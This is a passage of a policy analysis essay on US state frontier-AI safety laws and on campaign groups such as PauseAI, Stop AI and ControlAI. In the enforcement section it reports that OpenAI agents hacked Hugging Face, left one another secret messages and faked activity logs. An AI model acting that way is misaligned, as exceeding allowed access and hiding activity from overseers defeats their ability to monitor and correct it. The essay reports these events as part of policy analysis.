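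| Anthropic | "Good on balance" | In favor |
| OpenAI | Against | Against |

Although the sponsors asked for less in SB 53, OpenAI and trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still lobbied against it. Anthropic became a firmer supporter, but Newsom's opinion mattered most.

His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security." He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

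The objection about size can't have been decisive, because Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same feature. It covers only developers that train models with enormous computing power, and its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the time he signed it, the bill demanded much less of companies, and he had a report from his own experts to justify it.

### The governor's working group

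On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The resulting group's leaders were the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

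The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener rewrote SB 53 around it within weeks. The sponsors' letter of support then matched the bill to the report almost point by point. This made it hard for Newsom to say that the bill lacked evidence, and let him sign a Wiener bill without admitting that his veto had been wrong. The working group was itself a kind of intermediary. It did not represent members or make demands, but legislators and safety groups could adopt its conclusions knowing that the governor had chosen the people who reached them.

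The sponsors of SB 53 got less than the report would have supported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the experts had written that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that companies' claims needed independent checks. SB 53 relies heavily on trusting companies and requires little verification.

Legislators also cut back the bill in its final weeks. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' assessments of their internally used models confidential. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, a change that mattered the following summer. *California's AI Safety Law Beats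 New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 votes to 7.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice, reports that Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Other contributors to the report have gone to OpenAI and Coefficient Giving. There is no sign that Cuéllar's later job influenced his advice to Newsom, but critics of AI safety collect such connections.

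### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed Assemblyman Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was stronger than SB 53. It would have required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the bill lost an audit requirement during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence." The amended law closely follows SB 53 but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

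California's compromise probably made this easier. Wiener and the sponsors had accepted a disclosure law because Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, and a company lobbying Hochul could then cite that law as the reasonable standard.

The same compromise was the starting point for Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the tech lobby fought it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

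The negotiations in Illinois are the clearest case of safety groups and a frontier company working on the same bill. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers amended it to answer concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect companies' secrets. Lawmakers also moved the date back a year and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, but they kept the audits.

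Other states have taken steps toward audits without requiring any. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that in California, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and create a state registry of them. Fathom, another nonprofit, sponsored SB 813. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that Virginia has told a legislative commission to work out how to license auditors.

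| Law | Outside audits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not required | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required every year | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not required, but auditors must register | Registry fully running by January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study only | Possible bill in 2027 |

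No U.S. state therefore currently requires AI companies to have their frontier safety plans audited. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 1, 2026, according to the California Legislature's summary. The veto delayed audits, probably the provision the sponsors cared about most, by at least two years. Even Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company has followed its own plan.

### Federal attempts to override the states

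The Trump administration wants a single national policy and fewer state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that states have kept passing AI laws anyway. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed a law that would. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't displace state laws either.

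Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, has done its most useful work in this dispute. It doesn't sponsor California's bills. In November 2025, it argued that Congress should not copy SB 53 and then forbid states to go further, because the law sets no minimum standard for a company's safety plan. A company could publish a plan to do almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version. SB 53 also doesn't require a company that finds a catastrophic risk in one of its models to reduce that risk.

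ARI's argument was awkward for its allies, who had just celebrated the law. But it addressed a real danger that if advocates ask for less, opponents may treat a modest law as the permanent limit on regulation. California can revise SB 53 every year, whereas a federal version might last for decades.

### Subpoenas and super PACs

In 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized the company. The subpoenas were part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's involvement raised fair questions about who was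 funding it and whether it was coordinating with Musk. Encode denied taking Musk's money.

A company being sued by a rival may reasonably ask whether the rival is funding the company's critics, but it is much harder to see why the company would need a lobbyist's correspondence about a state bill. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, but answering one is expensive for a small nonprofit, and others like it will have noticed the expense.

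The pro-industry super PAC Leading the Future spent $7.6 million through a subsidiary to oppose Bores when he ran for Congress, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). The super PAC's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

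Political groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to support Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. But Bores lost the June 23 primary, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026).

The attack may have raised his profile, as some reporters thought, but he still lost. His defeat does not prove that the attack worked, since his side had more AI money than his opponents did and voters had several other candidates. Legislators elsewhere might draw the simpler lesson that sponsoring an AI safety bill brings a $7 million attack. Pritzker, at least, was not deterred and signed the Illinois law 13 days later.

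Anthropic's help also has a drawback, because when a company's money supports the legislators who write AI safety laws, it becomes easier to believe that those laws serve the company. ARI is especially exposed to this suspicion because its president, former congressman Brad Carson, also helped found Public First, a political network to which Anthropic gave $20 million. Wiener, who was running for Congress in 2026, had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

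### What enforcement shows so far

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project, the watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law, against OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its published safety plan called for special safeguards against a misbehaving model at that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not used them. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own plan.

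OpenAI denied violating the law, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called its own wording "ambiguous," but Calvin said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no company is publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53.

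Whoever is right about the wording, the case shows a weakness in SB 53. The law lets a company write the rules it must follow and later explain what it meant by them. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the next version of those rules vaguer.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, which was a more serious test. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois all define a reportable "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside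 all four.

A state official agreed, telling a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But METR's investigation, published about two weeks later, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. The state might have reached a different conclusion if it had had these findings. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that officials need a report to find out whether an incident was serious, but under these laws they get one only if the incident was serious.

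METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it to, and OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local reports that the investigators could look at just 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers might have done better. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he is not a neutral source. Even if it had, a yearly audit could easily have come at the wrong time to prevent the incident.

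Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, and the investigation may lead to enforcement of the law.

### Did asking for less work?

The case for the moderates is that they got SB 53 passed after an earlier veto. The law turned safety plans that companies had written voluntarily into legal obligations, and two more states copied it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology. OpenAI also came to support the law, and in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it by requiring companies to monitor models during development and protect them better.

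Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said stricter rules could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that start-ups would struggle with the cost of such rules. It may have had both motives. It changed its position a month after its models hacked another company, so the sponsors' moderation can't explain much of the change.

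The case against the sponsors is that they won disclosure requirements, which restrain companies very little. They more or less conceded this in their letter supporting SB 53, which assured legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." If that was true, the law made companies do little that they would not have done anyway. The fines are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue even for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

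One possible exception is OpenAI's August slowdown on Astra, a model that may have reached the top risk level in the company's safety plan. California's SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow that plan, so ignoring it would have been legally risky as well as embarrassing. OpenAI gave other reasons for the slowdown, and nothing public shows that SB 53 influenced the decision. But the law is meant to influence such decisions, so it would be worth asking OpenAI's lawyers whether it did.

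On the record so far, the second view better describes what the laws do. That doesn't mean the sponsors bargained badly. Newsom had already rejected SB 1047, so it was not an option in 2025, and the realistic alternative to a weak law was probably no law. The late cut to incident reporting is a fairer criticism of them. If the law had kept the original incident categories, the state might have had a right to a report on the worst AI incident of the following year.

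Companies also have a complaint, because their concessions did not stop further demands. The RAISE Act and then the Illinois audits followed SB 53. In September 2026 Wiener, Bores and the senators behind the New York and Illinois laws urged frontier companies to negotiate a safety agreement that third parties would verify, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. By December California had proposals that went much further. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the Assure Act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and regulate how they develop models. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes legislation from Bonta and a state senator that includes "speed limits" on AI. Safety advocates can correctly reply that the danger grew, but an executive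 deciding whether to support the next modest bill will remember that more demands followed the last one.

### Verdict

Legislators have put Encode's proposals into law, which is stronger evidence of credibility than an invitation to testify. Anthropic has backed its work, while OpenAI has treated it as a legal opponent. Encode lobbies for rules rather than a halt to AI development, but critics could easily label it "doomer" because Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm before he joined. It has made companies disclose more, but there is no publicly known case of it making one hold back a model.

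The Secure AI Project looks like the best negotiator of the four. It helped turn an expert report into a California law, and Illinois lawmakers amended an audit bill to satisfy both the group and Anthropic. It asks for much less than a pause in AI development. If the Illinois audits begin on time in 2028, the group will have helped establish outside checks that AI companies can't cancel.

Economic Security California has the least to lose from the label, because its main interests are elsewhere. It can speak to unions and Democratic legislators who have never thought much about runaway AI. A frontier company would have little reason to negotiate technical terms with it, and the group's director blamed the veto of SB 1047 on a "deep pocketed tech industry."

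ARI is better at defending state laws in Washington than at making deals there. Its tactics and demands are much more moderate than those of pause activists, but its president's links to Anthropic's political money make it a poor choice to negotiate with Anthropic's rivals. The White House also wants to override the state laws ARI defends.

None of the four sponsors can speak for activists. But the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, supported SB 53, so the sponsors can at least win such a group's support for a modest bill. A month after Newsom signed SB 53, the institute went on to campaign for the ban.

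## Campaign groups close to the pause movement

The sponsors of state laws can't speak for activists, so a company that wanted activists to ease off could talk to the campaign groups directly. These groups all want to stop or slow the most advanced AI, but their methods differ widely. Police have arrested members of Stop AI for blocking OpenAI's doors, while ControlAI's staff brief members of Britain's Parliament.

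### Four demands and a split

| Group | Demand | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | An end to frontier AI development | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Lawful protest, petitions and lobbying |
| Team Human | A global slowdown through international agreements | A petition that YouTube creators promote |
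| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Briefings for legislators, draft bills and advertising |

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI US is a separate organization under Holly Elmore, who says it vets volunteers and controls its messaging tightly to avoid any association with extreme views.

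Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them break the law in protest. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two others at OpenAI's offices, and that September he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

Members of Stop AI have also confronted moderates. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes one who climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. Another shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter.

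ControlAI is an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup that Connor Leahy runs. It once flew a blimp over an AI summit, but it doesn't organize demonstrations. Like Stop AI, it is very critical of the older AI safety organizations, and its strategy document includes more than 500 words attacking Open Philanthropy. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, its backers include Jaan Tallinn, so it shares a donor with many of the groups it criticizes.

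Team Human is the newest of the groups, and it is less clear who runs it. Its *#TeamHuman* website credits "your favorite creators," who have more than 300 million subscribers between them and include the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. But the Center for AI Safety, which reports on the campaign in its newsletter, is also to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. That role puts the center closer to pause activists than its own one-sentence statement of 2023 did.

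### Distancing in a crisis

In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member, Kirchner, had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people," and OpenAI told staff to shelter in place. That day, Stop AI denounced his actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing the following April.

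PauseAI US responded with a carefully worded statement that it did not work with Stop AI and had not done so since Stop AI began. Transformer reports that in 2024 PauseAI had organized a protest with the man Stop AI was now accusing. Both accounts can be true if the protest came before he started Stop AI, but a hostile reader would see a shared history.

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Within three days, someone had also fired a gun at it, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Authorities said hatred of AI motivated the first attack.

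The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) came out the same day and called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also condemned it and detailed the suspect's contact with the group. He had no role in PauseAI, but he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years, and moderators had warned him about one of them. The statement also disclosed that a moderator had started deleting his messages before colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

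Stop AI also responded quickly, but its first statement was mistaken. On the day of the attack, it said that to the best of its knowledge nobody ever associated with the group was involved, Common Dreams reported. Four days later, it said the suspect had joined its public online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and gone quiet after being told firmly that it would. Joining a forum is a very weak association, but the first statement had ruled out any association.

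These groups condemned the attack very quickly, but this helped them only a little. Some commentators had already called the suspect a "PauseAI activist." Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher who mapped the movement's funding, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. Condemning an attack doesn't address her objection to the groups' everyday message. To satisfy her, they would have to stop warning that AI could kill everyone. As X users pointed out in a Philadelphia Inquirer story (2026), AI executives have also said that the technology could cause disaster.

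Moderate organizations can distance themselves more easily from someone who has a formal role with them, which they can end, than from a stranger who reads their forum. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, but quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to AI risks.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

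ControlAI started contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it knew none of them. About three policy advisers asked for meetings, explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then invited each member to sign a statement. The fullest account is lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which is friendly to the campaign. It discloses that its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and many of its figures are ControlAI's own.

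By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected signatures from 125 politicians. Ninety-three signers sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, among the signers.

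ControlAI's campaign ranked at or near the top for speed in a comparison with eight others. The most similar was Zero Hour, which took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate and nature bill, a total that excludes the devolved legislatures. Counting only Westminster, ControlAI gained about six supporters a month and Zero Hour about four, a smaller gap than in the headline figures. Fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs supported ControlAI's campaign.

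The politicians signed a statement that is much milder than ControlAI's own program and doesn't mention a ban. They agreed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. They also praised specialized AI for helping science and medicine. A Labour MP could sign the statement without asking the government for more than it had already promised.

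ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain and restrict work that might lead to it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* adds that offenders could face large fines or prison, and that the government would have to seek a global ban. Signing the campaign statement did not commit anyone to this bill. Politicians are evidently willing to deal with a group that wants a ban, but this does not mean they want one themselves.

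### What followed

The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026, and lgonza credits ControlAI with leading the push for both. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first by asking how the government would keep AI controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. In the second, a peer recalled the Warnock committee, whose 14-day limit on embryo experiments helped set a global standard (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The precedent suits ControlAI because the committee set its limit before scientists had any prospect of reaching it.

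In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. On September 8 Sobel introduced ControlAI's full bill. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support this one but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

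ControlAI has had much less success with ministers than with ordinary members of Parliament, though ministers are the ones who could impose binding requirements on AI companies. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The gap is partly due to ControlAI's choice to concentrate on Parliament, and the group did brief the prime minister's office.

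ControlAI's avoidance of protest may also matter less than it seems. PauseAI's members demonstrate outside company offices, yet PauseAI UK (2026) told Parliament that it had helped organize a debate in December 2025 and coordinated a letter that more than 60 British politicians signed. The letter concerned safety commitments that AI companies had already made. In Britain, at least, politicians may care more about what a group asks them to sign than about whether it protests.

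### Burnham's call for human control

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has gone further on AI than his government's answer to Sobel might suggest. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he told the United Nations in September 2026 that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same gathering that he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

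On November 30 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

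Some of this resembles what ControlAI's allies had asked for. Sobel had urged the government to put AI safety on the G20's agenda when he argued for his bill. But Burnham had many other reasons to act, including the Hugging Face hack and the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown. Anthropic announced its training delay the same day Burnham spoke to the committee. ControlAI may have made members of Parliament more willing to welcome the speech, but there is no public evidence that it prompted the speech.

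Burnham also stopped short of the binding domestic rules that the 125 politicians had requested. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

Burnham's principle is also looser than ControlAI's bill. He wants humans to keep control, while the bill defines superintelligence by what a system is capable of, including getting around human authorities. A company whose extremely powerful model had so far obeyed its staff could claim to satisfy Burnham's principle but might still violate the bill if it became law.

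### Outside Britain

ControlAI gets meetings with lawmakers in other countries too. In about nine months, one employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers, and hearings on superintelligence followed. Over a similar period, with little more than one person working full-time in the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI is more open about its aim abroad, and its *Campaign Statement* for lawmakers outside Britain calls on Canada to negotiate an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

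Meeting a campaign group takes a legislator little effort, so these numbers show only that ControlAI is polite enough to get meetings. Pinsent Masons expected little progress for a ban that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning to introduce in the US Senate, because the Trump administration and the Republican majority want faster AI development. Emergency shutdown powers look more promising. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act had just appeared in Congress. Sobel's shutdown amendment also had cross-party sponsors.

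Britain is probably an unusually easy place to run this campaign. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads it, complained to Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and said that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI. A British politician can therefore oppose superintelligence on grounds of national independence, with little harm to companies that British voters think of as their own. An American legislator who supported a ban would be restricting some of the country's most valuable companies and giving critics a reason to say "doomer."

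### Should moderates keep away from activists?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks AI safety groups should have nothing to do with a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argued that the public would blame every safety organization for the worst behavior of protesters. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when people see the two as clearly distinct, which he thinks is unlikely if the same donors pay for both.

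Leicht also worries that donor funding could discredit public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a federal ban on state AI laws, after Steve Bannon and others had convinced them that ordinary voters opposed it. If safety donors had built that opposition beforehand, Leicht argues, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. Team Human is vulnerable to the same accusation. Six months before its launch was in the news, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups recruiting content creators at an event in Berkeley. Rober has 83 million subscribers and presumably doesn't need grants, but critics of AI safety have made similar accusations on weaker evidence.

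Leicht's last argument is that a movement can't change its demands as quickly as the technology changes. Someone who joined to stop models at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending a useless rule. People also join for other reasons, and their complaints may come to dominate the movement. One Team Human creator signed to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation. A founder of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI.

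PauseAI has already had trouble with outdated demands. Its website has proposed requiring developers to get approval before training models above roughly one billion parameters, a size an amateur can manage. It has also proposed restricting models likely to score above 86 percent on the MMLU general-knowledge test, which many harmless models now do. Some people who want a slowdown cite these proposals as evidence that PauseAI is careless with facts, and complain that it uses every available argument against AI, strong or weak. Defenders reply that the proposals are old. That is probably right, but a legislator who reads the website won't know which demands PauseAI still supports.

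PauseAI tells critics of protest that agreement among experts and the public doesn't become law unless people organize. It adds that without peaceful groups there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone." The suspect in the April attack had found two such groups, so these groups can't guarantee that no one turns to violence, though one case can't show how many other people they have calmed down.

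The claim about law has better evidence. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Three and a half years after the launch, Britain passed the world's first binding national climate law. ControlAI's supporters have sent MPs more than 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps 5 to 10 of its signatures. Private briefings were clearly the better way to collect signatures, but ControlAI hasn't yet won a law.

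The events of 2026 support only part of Leicht's case. People in the industry did blame "doomers" in general for the attack on Altman's home. But the September campaign by Trump's allies was mostly about donors and effective altruism, and critics attacked METR even though it had kept well away from protests. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, one of the narrow groups Leicht recommends, over suspected ties to Elon Musk, which avoiding activists would not have prevented.

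A moderate group may find it impractical to separate itself completely from pause campaigners. PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did teachers, actors, Christian leaders and Fathom, which sponsored one of California's laws on AI auditors. A group that refused to sign anything PauseAI had signed would also have to turn down statements backed by unions and churches. Keeping its money and staff separate would be easier and probably matters more, because critics spend much of their time tracing donors.

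### Verdict

PauseAI's split with Stop AI shows how hard it is for activists to make promises for one another. A bargain could divide activists again, as in Bueno de Mesquita's model.

Stop AI fails all three tests for an intermediary. Companies have a reason to talk to it, since it warned them of a possible attack, but it demands an end to their main business and is hostile to anyone who would accept less.

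PauseAI can get British politicians to sign a modest letter, but a frontier company has little reason to negotiate with it. PauseAI could offer to call off its protests in return for a concession. However, these protests are mostly small, and a promise from its founder, Joep Meindertsma, would not bind Holly Elmore's separate organization, PauseAI US, let alone Stop AI.

Team Human has by far the largest audience, and companies or governments could meet its demand gradually. If they agreed to a slowdown that outsiders could verify, the Center for AI Safety and the creators could tell millions of people that it was worth supporting. But Team Human is too new to have a record with officials or companies, and it wants international agreements, which no company can deliver. It has also endorsed the call for a ban on smarter-than-human AI, so some signers would probably want to keep campaigning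 after a slowdown.

Of these groups, ControlAI is the most credible with legislators, at least in Britain, but not yet with ministers, and it has no evident standing with companies. Its politeness has got its radical demand a hearing, but not much agreement. It is also the only group with something specific to trade. It could drop its bill in exchange for emergency shutdown powers and advise its 125 supporters to accept them. A government already considering narrower measures might be interested, but a company would gain little because the bill had little chance of passing. ControlAI has not publicly offered such a trade, and it has no authority over the protesters outside OpenAI's offices.
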